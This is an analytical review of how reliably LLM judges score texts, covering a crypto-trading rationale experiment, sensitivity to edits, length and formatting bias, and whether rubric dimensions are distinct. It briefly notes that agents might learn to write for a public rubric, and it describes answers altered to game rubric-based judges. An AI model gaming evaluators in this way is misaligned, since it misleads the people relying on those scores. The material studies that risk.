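Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average overall score. All three judges, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini, ranked it first, so self-preference can't explain the result. The other three agents' averages were within 0.027 points of one another, and their order depended on the judge. Chang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which wasn't one of the agents, to compare Qwen with Gemini. It scored Qwen 0.04 points higher, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.09, and they reported the lower three places as a tie.

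Using one judge would also have changed which differences between agents were significant. Of the 36 planned comparisons, 20 were significant after correction using the panel's scores. Claude's scores alone gave 27, of which 18 were among the panel's 20. GPT-5.5's gave 23, also with 18 in common, and Gemini's gave 19, with 12 in common. A single judge can produce more significant differences just by applying its own preferences consistently, so Claude's higher count isn't evidence that it is a better judge.

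### How the controls scored

These are the overall scores, averaged over the three judges:

| Texts | Number | Mean | Median | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,000 | 4.35 | 4.50 | 4.33 to 4.61 |
| Plain-correct | 50 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 1.48 to 1.58 |
| Rich-wrong | 50 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.33 to 1.53 |

The rich-wrong texts scored as low as predicted, and Chang and colleagues conclude that the panel penalises wrong reasoning whatever its style. The plain-correct texts scored 2.81 points below ordinary ones (95% interval 2.77 to 2.85), more than five times the threshold for verbosity bias. Chang and colleagues call this result the experiment's central warning.

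Together, the two results weaken the conclusion about wrong reasoning. The plain-correct texts scored almost as low as the rich-wrong texts, so the judges may have marked down both sets for some reason other than errors. If the plain-correct texts had scored around 4, the low scores of the rich-wrong texts would be good evidence that the judges had noticed the errors. One check is to ask judges for their reasons. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), which tests judges against a deliberately incomplete record, scores their findings by the reasons they give, because a judge can easily flag a text for the wrong reason. Under the same rule, a judge in the trading experiment would get credit for a low score only if it named the planted error.

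### Whether brevity explains the low scores

Among ordinary rationales, length had almost no linear relationship with the overall score (a correlation of −0.077). Chang and colleagues therefore rule out a steady reward for length and propose instead that texts below about 60 tokens receive a severe penalty.

If so, short ordinary rationales should suffer too. Chang and colleagues counted them:

| Agent | Rationales under 60 tokens |
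|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 250 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 of 250 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 of 250 (2.8%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 211 of 250 (84.4%) |

If Gemini's short rationales had scored 1.54, like the plain-correct controls, and its longer ones 4.35, its average would have been about 2.0 (0.844 × 1.54 + 0.156 × 4.35). Its actual average was within 0.009 points of GPT-5.5's and 0.018 of Qwen's, although those agents wrote almost nothing below 60 tokens.

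Chang and colleagues don't break down the scores of ordinary rationales by length, so this argument is an inference from their averages. The same averages limit how low Gemini's short texts could have scored. The four agents averaged 4.35 overall. Even if Claude had scored a perfect 5, the other three would have averaged about 4.13, and their scores were so close that Gemini's average must have been at least 4.12. If all of Gemini's longer texts had also scored 5, its short ones must still have averaged about 3.95.

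A simpler calculation that ignores the differences between agents leads to the same conclusion. Of the 1,000 ordinary rationales, 218 were short. If these had averaged 1.54 and all the others had scored 5, the overall average would have been 4.25, which is below the actual 4.35.

The plain-correct controls therefore scored at least 2.4 points below Gemini's short rationales, and having fewer than 60 tokens can't explain that difference. Brevity may still have lowered the scores of Gemini's short rationales by up to about one point on average, since they could have averaged as little as 3.95. Chang and colleagues are right to be cautious about Gemini's rank, because the lower three agents scored so close together that even a penalty of 0.05 could have changed their order.

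Scores could also drop suddenly at some length well below 60 tokens. The design set only an upper limit for the controls, so many of them may have had 20 or 30 tokens while Gemini's rationales had 50. The controls and the ordinary texts may also have been counted differently. Chang and colleagues counted the ordinary texts by splitting them at spaces, but if the limit for the controls counted the word pieces that models process, 60 tokens would be only about 45 English words. Plotting scores against length for the controls and Gemini's rationales together would show whether scores drop suddenly at a lower length.

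Evidence from other judges doesn't suggest a strong general preference for length, but it comes from a different task. Norman and colleagues measured verbosity bias below 0.011 in all 21 judges on MT-Bench, which has them compare pairs of chatbot answers. They warn against extending this result to other rubrics and tasks.

### Other explanations

The lack of hedging may rightly have lowered the plain-correct texts' scores for uncertainty handling, but that is only one of six equally weighted dimensions. Even a fall from 5 to 1 would lower the overall score by 4/6, or 0.67 points, leaving more than 2 of the 2.81 points unexplained. There is also some evidence that judges often miss overconfidence. In Chen and colleagues' study of scientific claims, judges noticed edits that made a claim more forceful, such as by removing a hedge, less often than edits that made it cover more cases.

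The plain-correct texts may also have left out much of what the anchors asked for. An invented example shows how a text could meet the requirements for these controls and still say very little:

"Bitcoin has risen 1.2% in the last hour. Volume is rising and volatility is falling. Buy."

This text is short, cites three features and contains no hedging language. It omits the position's size, the portfolio's limits, the risks and the forecast's uncertainty, so it could deserve a 1 on four of the six dimensions even if the trade is sensible and within every limit.

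The average of 1.54 means that at least five of the six dimensions averaged 2.62 or less. The dimensions have equal weight, so their averages add up to 6 × 1.54 = 9.24. If two had averaged more than 2.62, the other four would have had to average less than 1, which the scale doesn't allow. Omissions could produce such widespread low scores if the texts were as bare as the example, with a 1 on four dimensions and weak scores on the other two, but not if the texts covered, say, both the limits and the position size adequately.

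*Judging the Judges* (2026) offers a way to separate the effect of missing content from the effect of length. Some of its controlled pairs compare an answer with a version padded without new facts, and others compare an answer with a version that has content cut out. A judge biased toward length would choose the longer answer in both kinds of pair. The study's Claude judge slightly favored the unpadded answers, but chose the complete answer over the truncated one with an accuracy of 0.96. Such a judge could give a terse trading rationale a very low score for missing content, without any bias toward length. If Chang and colleagues' judges behaved the same way, the plain-correct controls would mostly show that incomplete texts score badly.

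#### A fault shared by both sets of controls

The two sets of controls were meant to be opposites in both style and correctness, yet their average scores differed by only 0.10 points. Both sets may have shared a feature that ordinary rationales lacked. For example, they might have cited prices that didn't match the data given to the judge, or repeated the same few sentences with small changes. If so, the scores may reflect how the controls were made.

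The plain-correct texts also received very similar scores. A one-point change by one judge on one dimension moves the panel's average by 1/18, or about 0.06 points. The middle half of the plain-correct scores spanned only 0.10 points, less than two such changes. Scores for fifty rationales about different market situations would normally vary more. This uniformity is consistent with texts written from a template, but also with the omission explanation, because texts that leave out the same things should get the same low marks.

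Chang and colleagues checked whether a judge from the same model family as the writer of the controls had favoured the controls. Removing that judge changed neither result (a difference of 0.00), so the low scores don't depend on that judge. This check can't detect a fault that all three judges noticed.

#### Scores near the bottom of the scale

The lowest possible mark is 1. With whole-number marks, an average of 1.44 means that at least 56% of the marks for the rich-wrong texts were 1, and an average of 1.54 means that at least 46% of the marks for the plain-correct texts were 1. The judges might have marked the rich-wrong texts much lower if the scale had allowed it, so the small gap between the two averages doesn't show that the texts were equally bad by the judges' standards.

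Chang and colleagues go further and write that the panel cannot reliably separate correctness from "rhetorical absence" among terse texts. But all their terse controls were correct. To test this claim, they would also have needed terse texts that were wrong.

#### The two missing kinds of control

The experiment also lacked rich-correct controls made the same way as the others. Ordinary rationales are a poor substitute because other models wrote them, nobody had established that they were correct, and most of Gemini's were short.

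The difference between the plain-correct and rich-wrong scores, 1.54 − 1.44 = 0.10, gives only the substance effect minus the style effect, so the published scores fit large effects and small ones equally well. Suppose plain-wrong texts would have scored 1.0. If rich-correct controls had scored 4.35, like the ordinary rationales, the substance effect would be about 1.7 and the style effect about 1.6, so both would strongly affect the judges. If rich-correct controls had scored only 1.6, the effects would be 0.35 and 0.25, and the obvious conclusion would be that something was wrong with the controls.

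### What the new anchors changed

Because agreement on constraint awareness was low, Chang and colleagues tested the stricter anchors described earlier, which required written-out arithmetic for a 5. They left the other five dimensions unchanged. GPT-5.5 then rescored 120 of the ordinary texts.

Its average score for constraint awareness fell by 0.42 points (95% interval 0.33 to 0.51), and the standard deviation rose from 0.60 to 0.81. Claude ranked first under the old anchors, but under the new ones Qwen came first, followed by Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini. Chang and colleagues suggest that Claude had earned some of its score under the old anchors by discussing constraints at length without checking the numbers.

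The fall in scores shows that the wording of the anchors meaningfully affects how this judge scores, but not that the new scores are more accurate. A stricter requirement should lower the average whether or not it improves the measurement. Scores can spread out because the judge distinguishes better between texts or because it makes more random errors. Nobody checked whether the texts that scored well under the new anchors had the right figures.

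The new ranking is also uncertain. If the sample contained 30 texts from each agent, a standard deviation of 0.81 would give the difference between two agents' averages a standard error of about 0.2 points, unless pairing the decisions reduced it. A small lead could easily disappear in another sample. Gemini may have ranked last because it checked the limits less carefully, or because its rationales were too short to include the written arithmetic that now earned a 5.

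Chang and colleagues cite DeepSeek's scores as further evidence. Using the old anchors, DeepSeek scored Qwen 0.45 points higher than Gemini on constraint awareness. This supports the order of those two agents, but it provides little evidence about the effect of rewriting the anchors and none about Claude's loss of first place.

The main open question is whether the new anchors improve agreement among the judges. Disagreement among three judges prompted the rewrite, but only one of them has used the new anchors. The other two might now agree with that judge, or they might disagree about new questions, such as whether a rationale that includes a calculation of leverage but not of cash deserves a 3 or a 4. Chang and colleagues say the question remains open until the full panel scores the sample.

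*Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a related study by the same group, shows another difficulty with interpreting a rewrite. Four models classified 253 answers that Japanese companies gave to investors into five categories, from strong refusal to strong commitment. One answer, to a question about raising the dividend, was roughly "We take the point seriously and will consider it positively." Read literally, this is a weak commitment, but in Japanese business it can be a polite way of promising nothing.

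The researchers tried five versions of the instructions. Labels from any two versions matched for only 70.0% to 83.4% of the answers. An instruction to read the answers pragmatically moved 27.5% of the known weak commitments into the neutral category. However, the versions also differed in their examples and length, so the researchers don't attribute the shift to the change of meaning alone. The same uncertainty applies to the new constraint awareness anchors, which changed the standard and the wording together. A second rewrite of the anchors that keeps the detail but drops the arithmetic requirement could help separate the two effects.

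### The authors' caveats and the tests still to run

Chang and colleagues do not claim to have measured investment skill. They make only a qualified claim about Claude's first place, partly because of the plain-correct results. They point out that the agents traded only cryptocurrencies, using price data and no company reports, and that a rationale may not reflect how an agent reached its decision. Agents might also learn to write for the rubric once it is public.

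The experiment had no panel of human experts. Chang and colleagues argue that experts would not provide the truth either, because they also have to judge a decision before its outcome is known and may favour a polished memo. That is a fair reason not to treat expert scores as correct, but experts could still have checked whether the plain-correct texts met the anchors, which doesn't depend on future returns.

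Chang and colleagues propose adjusting scores for length in the next version. They would count this as a success if the plain-correct texts no longer scored more than 0.5 points below ordinary ones. This assumes that length causes the gap. An adjustment based on ordinary rationales would do almost nothing if it were linear, because length and score were nearly unrelated in those rationales. An adjustment based on the controls could raise the controls' scores enough to meet the target without making the judges any better at recognising correct reasoning. It might also give undeserved points to Gemini's short rationales, which already scored well.

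The other proposed tests would be more informative. They would compare rationales matched for length, paraphrase texts without changing the facts, and change the facts while keeping the style the same.

Existing scores could reduce some of the uncertainty. The plain-correct texts' scores on each dimension would show whether they scored lowest on the dimensions where they left something out. Low scores for texts that clearly met an anchor would suggest a cause other than omission. The average score for Gemini's 211 short rationales would replace the lower limit of 3.95 with an actual figure.

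New texts would be needed to tell the remaining explanations apart. The most useful would be rich-correct controls from the same source as the existing controls. Scores around 4 would make a fault shared by all the controls unlikely, while scores near 1.5 would mean the controls needed repair before anyone drew conclusions about the judges. A tester could also add the position size, the check against the limits and a justified hedge to the plain-correct texts, one at a time and in as few words as possible. If the scores rose to about 4 while the texts stayed under 60 tokens, missing content would explain most of the penalty.

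## What tests of style and substance have found in LLM judges

In the trading experiment, the control rationales differed from the ordinary ones in content, length and origin, so any of these differences could explain their low scores. Other researchers have changed one property of a text at a time, which makes their results easier to interpret, though each study covers only a few kinds of edit.

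### Changing the substance and keeping the style

Chen and colleagues ran the most direct test of sensitivity, using the edits to scientific claims described earlier. They had seven judges, mostly small or inexpensive models, grade the sentences for overreach. For each judge, they picked a cut-off that kept the invariance, S, at 0.90 or higher.

| Judge | S | R | R for broader claims | R for more forceful claims |
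|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

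On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the substantive ones. Even Haiku, the most sensitive judge, missed more than two in five. (The paper's discussion gives Haiku's invariance as 0.945, but that is the average for all seven judges.)

S is high partly because the cut-offs were chosen to keep it above 0.90. The main finding is that the judges had little sensitivity left at that level. Nemotron and DeepSeek can be compared most directly because they have the same S, and Nemotron caught nearly twice as many substantive edits as DeepSeek. GLM and Llama had a higher S than the others, so stricter cut-offs may explain part of their low R.

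Random variation can't explain much of Haiku's result, even though Haiku reproduced its own grade only 41% of the time. Random variation should affect verdicts after both kinds of edit, and Haiku changed its verdict after only 8.3% of the harmless edits.

The judges had a harder task than the annotators, who saw the two versions side by side, while each judge graded one sentence at a time. People might also miss some of these edits if they saw only one version, but the study reports no human results for that task. The judges' task is still the relevant one because rubric scoring usually works one text at a time.

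S also covers less than its name suggests, because the harmless edits that passed the annotators' check changed only formatting, formality or the order of clauses. Both kinds of edit that lengthened a sentence failed the check, so these figures don't show whether extra words sway the judges.

### Which changes the judges missed

The judges' sensitivity depended heavily on the kind of edit:

| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Share of verdicts that changed |
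|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | yes | 0.445 |
| Extend the claim to a neighbouring field | yes | 0.445 |
| Delete the conditions of the observation | yes | 0.379 |
| Restate one observation as a general fact | yes | 0.358 |
| Widen the population | yes | 0.299 |
| Add an intensifier, such as "substantially" | yes | 0.235 |
| Delete a hedge | yes | 0.210 |
| Reorder clauses | no | 0.084 |
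| Make the wording more formal | no | 0.053 |
| Change the formatting | no | 0.029 |

Judges detected a stronger quantifier more than twice as often as a deleted hedge. Edit size doesn't explain the difference, because the quantifier edits typically changed a sentence's length by less (3.2%) than the hedge deletions did (4.2%).

Chen and colleagues suggested when they recorded their predictions that deletions are hard to notice because they leave a fluent sentence with no trace of what is missing. The results only partly fit this explanation, because judges also missed most of the added intensifiers, which are visible in the text, and noticed deleted conditions fairly often.

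Judges were more sensitive to broader claims than to more forceful ones, by 0.121 (bootstrap interval 0.052 to 0.189). The difference was in the same direction for all seven judges, though for Llama it was only 0.003. The two groups overlap, however. Deleting conditions counts as making a claim more forceful, and judges caught it more often than two of the four kinds of broader claim. A different grouping, devised after the results were in, separates explicit statements of scope from words for certainty and degree. It accounts for 50% of the variation between edit types, compared with 40% for the planned grouping. With only seven edit types, this difference is too small to settle which grouping is right.

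The model that checked the edits showed a similar weakness. When asked whether the edited sentence claimed more than the original, it flagged 24.1% of 957 edits that broadened a claim and 8.8% of 794 that made a claim more forceful. People hadn't confirmed all of these edits, so some may not have changed the claim. But the model was given both sentences at once, which suggests that side-by-side comparison doesn't solve the problem.

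A judge that overlooks deleted hedges might score "uncertainty handling" poorly. But these judges were looking for overreach in general, and anchors that mention hedges might help a judge notice them. To find out, a tester would have to delete justified hedges from rationales and have the judge score the edited rationales on that dimension.

Chen and colleagues planned to test whether repeated votes or a panel of judges would raise sensitivity as well as invariance, but they haven't run either. They also haven't tried a finer grading scale, which might reveal changes that a coarse one misses. They planned to test whether asking a model to be accurate makes its claims narrower but more forceful. The paper's abstract and conclusion present this effect as a finding, but the results section lists it as not measured. The team hasn't collected new labels to measure how much leaky public labels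 inflate judges' apparent accuracy.

### Changing the style and keeping the substance

Walsh and Ivan tested their scorer on 545 short answers from 318 students, chosen to cover the full range of scores. GPT-5 models first look for features of a skill, such as ways of resolving a conflict, and a regression fitted to human ratings then turns those features into a score from 1 to 5. The effect size, Cohen's *d*, is the average change, measured in standard deviations.

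| Version of the answers | Average score | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.11 | |
| Second copy of the answer added | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Sentence naming the tested skill added | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| Summary of the scenario added | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Stock phrase added | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| Errors in 30% of characters | 2.98 | −0.11 |
| Errors in 40% of characters | 2.24 | −0.70 |
| Rewritten at the simplest reading level | 2.89 | −0.19 |
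| Rewritten at the most complex reading level | 3.22 | 0.10 |
| Matched with another question on the same skill | 2.38 | −0.62 |
| Matched with a question on a different skill | 1.69 | −1.33 |

The stock phrase was a promise to be respectful, non-confrontational and non-judgmental. It raised the average score by only 0.17 points, but the standard deviation fell from 1.17 to 1.02. That would happen if the phrase raised the scores of the answers with the least substance the most. Some of the gain may be deserved, since respect is part of the skills being tested.

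Spelling errors had little effect until the text was almost unreadable. With errors in 30% of characters, a sentence about the scorer's robustness became "These esflts indicape that ofur ecsrind sytv ails rnobstOo speloiVg errgprs." The errors were random letters, which should be harder to read than people's usual mistakes.

Reading level mattered slightly more than the individual effect sizes suggest. Every rewrite came from the same model, so it makes sense to compare them with one another, as Reber and colleagues recommended. The average score rose from 2.89 for the simplest version, at about a third-grade reading level, to 3.22 for the most complex, at about a thirteenth-grade level. That difference of 0.33 would fall outside the ±0.3 limits used as an example earlier. But the simplest versions were also shorter, at 42 words compared with 49, so they may have lost some content.

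The mismatched answers tested sensitivity. Answers paired with a question about a different skill got the lowest possible score 35% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the original answers. Answers paired with a different question about the same skill scored better. The scorer checks answers to every question on a skill for the same features, so it can credit sensible remarks about collaboration that don't address the situation in the question.

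The two-step design may explain much of this insensitivity to writing quality, since the scorer detects only chosen features and a regression sets their weights. A general-purpose model scoring with a rubric can respond to other features of the text, and no regression fixes how much each one counts.

### Why studies of length disagree

Norman and colleagues found tiny verbosity biases in 21 judges, measured as the correlation between the difference in length of two answers and the judge's choice. *Judging the Judges*, whose experiments date from April to June 2025, reports much larger preferences in five of the same judges, so testing different models can't explain the difference between the studies.

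In its 50 padded pairs, the longer answer was meant to add no new facts, so the right verdict was a tie. The preference score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so it runs from −1 to 1.

| Judge | Correlation with length, MT-Bench | Preference for longer answer, basic prompt | With step-by-step reasoning | With reasoning, a rubric and both orders |
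|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

Both sets of results can be true because they came from very different pairs. Two MT-Bench answers usually differ in quality, which gives the judge a better reason than length to choose one. The longer answer may be more complete or may just ramble, and these cases shift the correlation in opposite directions. In the padded pairs, length is almost the only difference, so even a mild preference about length can decide the verdict. When the shorter answer had lost real content, the same five judges chose the complete one in 88% to 100% of pairs.

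The MT-Bench correlations also warrant caution. With 2,391 pairs, a correlation would typically vary by about 0.02 through chance alone, yet all 21 are within about half that distance of zero. This is surprising even though the judges' chance errors are related because they saw the same pairs. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, so a real association could have cancelled out if the calculation didn't reverse the lengths along with the answers.

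With 50 padded pairs, the standard error of a preference score can be as high as 0.14, so Claude's −0.12 is weak evidence that it prefers short answers. It clearly lacked the strong preference for long answers that Llama and Gemini Pro showed. One model wrote all the padding, and other kinds might have a different effect.

The prompt also affected the judges' preferences. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step moved its preference from −0.04 to 0.26, and Claude's also changed sign. *Judging the Judges* suggests that elaborate prompts may make longer answers seem more thorough.

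Those prompts also improved agreement with people. With the prompt that combined reasoning and a rubric, agreement with human votes on MT-Bench rose from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude, from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini Flash, and from 65.0% to 69.5% for Llama. All three judges' preference for longer answers also rose, although the increases for Gemini Flash and Llama were small enough to be due to chance. Choosing a prompt by its agreement with people could therefore produce a judge with a stronger preference for longer answers.

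### Formatting

Formatting had a larger effect than length in *Judging the Judges*. Judges compared two versions of the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings, lists and bold type. On the same scale from −1 to 1, the preference for formatted text was 0.76 for Gemini Pro, 0.72 for Gemini Flash, 0.68 for Claude, 0.40 for Llama and 0.10 for GPT-4o. These figures average over both orders of presentation, so they don't reflect a preference for whichever answer came first.

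Headings can make an answer easier to read, so a judge's preference for them isn't necessarily a fault. On 30 of the pairs, two people preferred the formatted version 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o preferred it at least 73% of the time. The human figure is rough because one of the two people was the study's author, and the two agreed on only 53% of pairs. The preference also varied by subject. Claude always chose the formatted version for mathematics but had no overall preference in creative writing.

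Chen and colleagues found that formatting changed only 2.9% of verdicts, but they tested just 20 formatting edits, and there is little to format in a single sentence. Their judges also graded each sentence alone on one narrow question. Headings probably matter more when a judge has to pick the better of two equally good answers. Results from pairwise comparison therefore may not apply to rubric scores, or the reverse.

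### When restyling doesn't help

In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) rewrote mathematics answers from real high-school exams in a standard style to test whether style was the main reason LLM judges misjudged them. If it was, the rewriting should fix many of the errors. Experts had marked 224 answers to 14 problems, and four LLM judges then scored them using the reference solution and a step-by-step rubric.

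The judges differed from the experts by at least two points on 26.3% to 48.7% of the answers, and no judge matched the experts on more than 38%. When a second person marked 50 of the answers, the two human marks were identical 82% of the time and never differed by two points or more.

Mao and colleagues then took 72 answers that Gemini 3 Pro had misjudged by at least two points and rewrote them in a standard format, keeping the student's logic. Gemini still misjudged 64 of them (88.9%) by at least two points and gave only two the exact mark. The improvement in the other eight may overstate the benefit of rewriting, because some badly misjudged answers would probably be scored more accurately a second time without it. The test covers only answers the judge had got wrong, so it can't show how often style changes a correct score.

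A review of 64 serious errors by the judge points to problems with substance. In 26 cases, the judge often gave partial credit after a calculation error when the rubric allowed none. In another 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic, such as a missing condition. The other 18 involved skipped steps or unusual layout. Rewriting a solution while preserving its logic can't supply a skipped step.

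Changing the judge's instructions didn't help either. Asking Gemini to verify the work before scoring raised the share of serious errors from 28.7% to 34.8%. Having several agents vote slightly increased exact agreement with the experts, but the share of serious errors was 31.2%.

All four judges did better on language models' solutions to the same problems. Gemini made serious errors on 12.8% of these, less than half its rate on the students' answers, while DeepSeek-V3.2's rate fell only from 48.7% to 43.4%. Mao and colleagues attribute the gap to the greater variety of human mistakes, and their analysis of the errors supports this explanation. The mix of correct and faulty solutions may also have contributed, because a fully correct solution is usually easier to mark. Model-written control rationales may therefore make a judge look more accurate than it would be on human writing, though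 this matters less if the judge will only score AI agents.

### Answers altered to appeal to a rubric

A judge can use a rubric to decide what to look for, but it can also match answers to the rubric superficially. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Curse of Knowledge*, using 1,056 pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. They instructed a model to make the weaker answer more appealing under a rubric while preserving its meaning. Six judges, all older models such as GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored the answers with and without the rubric.

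On the original pairs, the rubric improved accuracy for five of the six judges, by up to 3.3 percentage points. On the altered pairs, it lowered accuracy for all six, by 0.1 to 2.2 points. These small losses understate how much more vulnerable every judge became to the alterations, which reduced accuracy by at most 3.9 points without the rubric and by 2.5 to 7.3 points with it.

Li and colleagues report that reasoning models are generally more affected. With the rubric, DeepSeek-R1 lost 2.2 points on the altered pairs and DeepSeek-V3 lost 0.9, but o4-mini and GPT-4o-mini both lost only about 0.1. Some alterations may also have improved the weaker answer, in which case a judge that preferred it would not be wrong. People found such improvements in six of the 25 attacks they checked in Roy and colleagues' study of exploitable rubrics.

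### Which failures recur

LLM judges fail most consistently by missing changes in substance. All seven judges tested by Chen and colleagues missed many small edits to scientific claims, and all four tested by Mao and colleagues made serious errors on at least a quarter of the exam answers. Judges also commonly favor formatting when they compare whole answers, though the strength of this preference depends on the subject, and GPT-4o largely lacked it.

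For length, however, the direction of the preference can change with the judge or with the prompt alone. The low scores for terse but correct trading rationales aren't yet evidence of a general penalty for brevity, since missing content may explain them. Sensitivity to hedges may depend on the dimension being scored, but these studies didn't compare dimensions.

LLM judges vary greatly in how often they miss errors. Norman and colleagues also tested their judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 items labelled for objective correctness. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 matched about 96% of the labels, but Llama 3.3 70B matched only 66%. On MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, the same three judges all matched 84% to 85%. A judge can therefore agree with human preferences as well as the best models do and still be much worse at recognising a correct answer.

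JudgeBench doesn't hold style constant, and telling a right answer from a wrong one may be easier than noticing a deleted hedge. Gemini's and Claude's high scores therefore don't show that they would have done well on Chen and colleagues' edits. Both models date from February 2026, so these results are weak evidence of how often the strongest judges of late 2026 make the same mistakes.

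## Telling one dimension apart from the others

A judge that lowers its score for constraint awareness whenever a rationale breaks a limit may be lowering every score because the text is worse overall, rather than measuring constraint awareness. A tester who looks at only one dimension can't detect this, even with control rationales that cross style with correctness, because a fall in general quality produces the same substance effect as a fall in the named quality.

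Discriminant validity is the degree to which a score for one quality is distinct from the scores for other qualities. Without it, a firm that reads "weak on constraints, strong on uncertainty" from a set of scores may be interpreting noise.

### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed testing discriminant validity with a multitrait-multimethod matrix. A researcher measures several traits, each with several methods, and tabulates all the correlations. Measurements of the same trait by different methods should correlate strongly, and more strongly than measurements of different traits. Scores for different traits can correlate just because they come from the same method, so the researcher looks at those correlations separately.

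For a rubric, the traits are the dimensions and the methods can be different judges. Here are some invented correlations:

| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Constraint awareness from judge A and from judge B | 0.60 |
| Constraint awareness from judge A, information use from judge B | 0.58 |
| Constraint awareness and information use, both from judge A | 0.85 |

The first row shows that the judges' scores for constraint awareness agree reasonably well. But judge A's score for constraint awareness predicts judge B's score for information use almost as well as it predicts judge B's score for constraint awareness, so the judges mostly agree about something the two dimensions share. Weighted kappa covers only the comparison in the first row, so a dimension can meet an agreement threshold without being distinct from the other dimensions.

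This works only if the methods differ. Two LLM judges that share a shortcut are nearly one method, so a human rater, or a program that checks the limits, gives a more independent comparison. The matrix also needs enough cases. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses one to compare two personality questionnaires that 25 models answered, and requires low correlations between unrelated traits. With 25 models, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.2, so it is hard to show that a correlation is low.

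*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 did badly on this kind of comparison when it scored summaries for four qualities, including fluency and relevance. Its scores for one quality sometimes correlated better with human scores for a different quality than with human scores for the same one. For most pairs of qualities, its scores also correlated with each other much more than the human scores did.

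### Damaging one quality at a time

Edits give more direct evidence than correlations. The tester takes a good rationale, makes several versions that each damage one quality, and has the judge score every version on every dimension. The results go into an edit-by-dimension table. In this invented example, each cell gives the average fall in score:

| Edit | Constraint awareness | Information use | Uncertainty handling |
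|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the check against the limits | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Remove the market data behind the trade | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Remove a justified warning about volatility | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.1 |

Each column shows how the edits change one dimension's score. Removing the warning lowers uncertainty handling by 1.1, and the other edits hardly change it. Removing the check lowers constraint awareness by only 0.4, and removing the market data lowers it by nearly as much. A rough measure of how specific each dimension is comes from taking the fall caused by its matching edit and subtracting the average fall caused by the other two: 0.95 for uncertainty handling, 0.6 for information use and 0.2 for constraint awareness.

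A low score for constraint awareness is therefore weak evidence about whether the writer checked the limits. The score moved by only 0.4, well short of the 1.0 that the example specification required for a serious error. Because it moved in the right direction, a tester who looked only at the first cell might think the dimension worked. The information use score is probably a better way to find missing checks.

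Comparing cells across a row takes more care, because judges may use a narrower range of scores on some dimensions. For example, if ordinary scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 for constraint awareness and 0.9 for information use, removing the check lowers both scores by one standard deviation. The first row would then look less odd, but constraint awareness still wouldn't be specific, because removing the market data would lower it by three quarters of a standard deviation.

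The table also needs enough base items. With 100 items and a standard deviation of 1 point, the 95% interval around the specificity of 0.2 runs from about 0.0 to 0.4, so constraint awareness might have no specificity.

In Chen and colleagues' terms, the diagonal cells test sensitivity and the off-diagonal cells test invariance. The off-diagonal cells are a harder test of invariance than cosmetic edits because the text has become worse, but the judge should not lower its score for a dimension that the damage doesn't affect.

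### When a spillover is legitimate

Some edits should lower two scores. A check against the limits uses the account's equity and current holding, so removing the check also removes some of that data from the rationale. The information score should therefore fall if its anchors cover account data. If they cover only market data, the fall of 0.9 is an error.

Neither reading explains why the targeted score in the first cell barely falls, provided that the edited text lacks the check and the anchors require one. Overlap between two qualities can explain only why a second score falls. Before scoring anything, the tester should list in the specification which other scores each edit could legitimately lower.

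Hu and colleagues set out which of 11 criteria each of 18 edits could lower. They arranged the criteria in a tree and allowed an edit to lower the criterion it targeted and any broader criterion that included it. A spelling mistake could lower grammaticality, fluency and readability, for example, but not informativeness. They had 40 annotators judge a sample of the edits. With detailed definitions, the annotators' judgements matched the expected effects 94.4% of the time.

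GPT-3.5 then scored 1,000 texts and their edited versions, one criterion at a time. These are some of the average falls:

| Edit | Grammaticality | Coherence | No contradictions | No unsupported claims | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Swap sentences | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Contradict the source | 2.78 | 2.91 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 2.52 |
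| Add unsupported details | 0.41 | 0.22 | 1.18 | 2.17 | 0.23 |
| Delete a sentence | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.11 |

Contradicting the source lowered the grammaticality score by 2.78 points, although the sentences were still grammatical. The judge made the opposite error with coherence and informativeness, barely lowering either score when Hu and colleagues damaged that quality in the text. Adding details gave a better pattern, because the score for unsupported claims fell the most.

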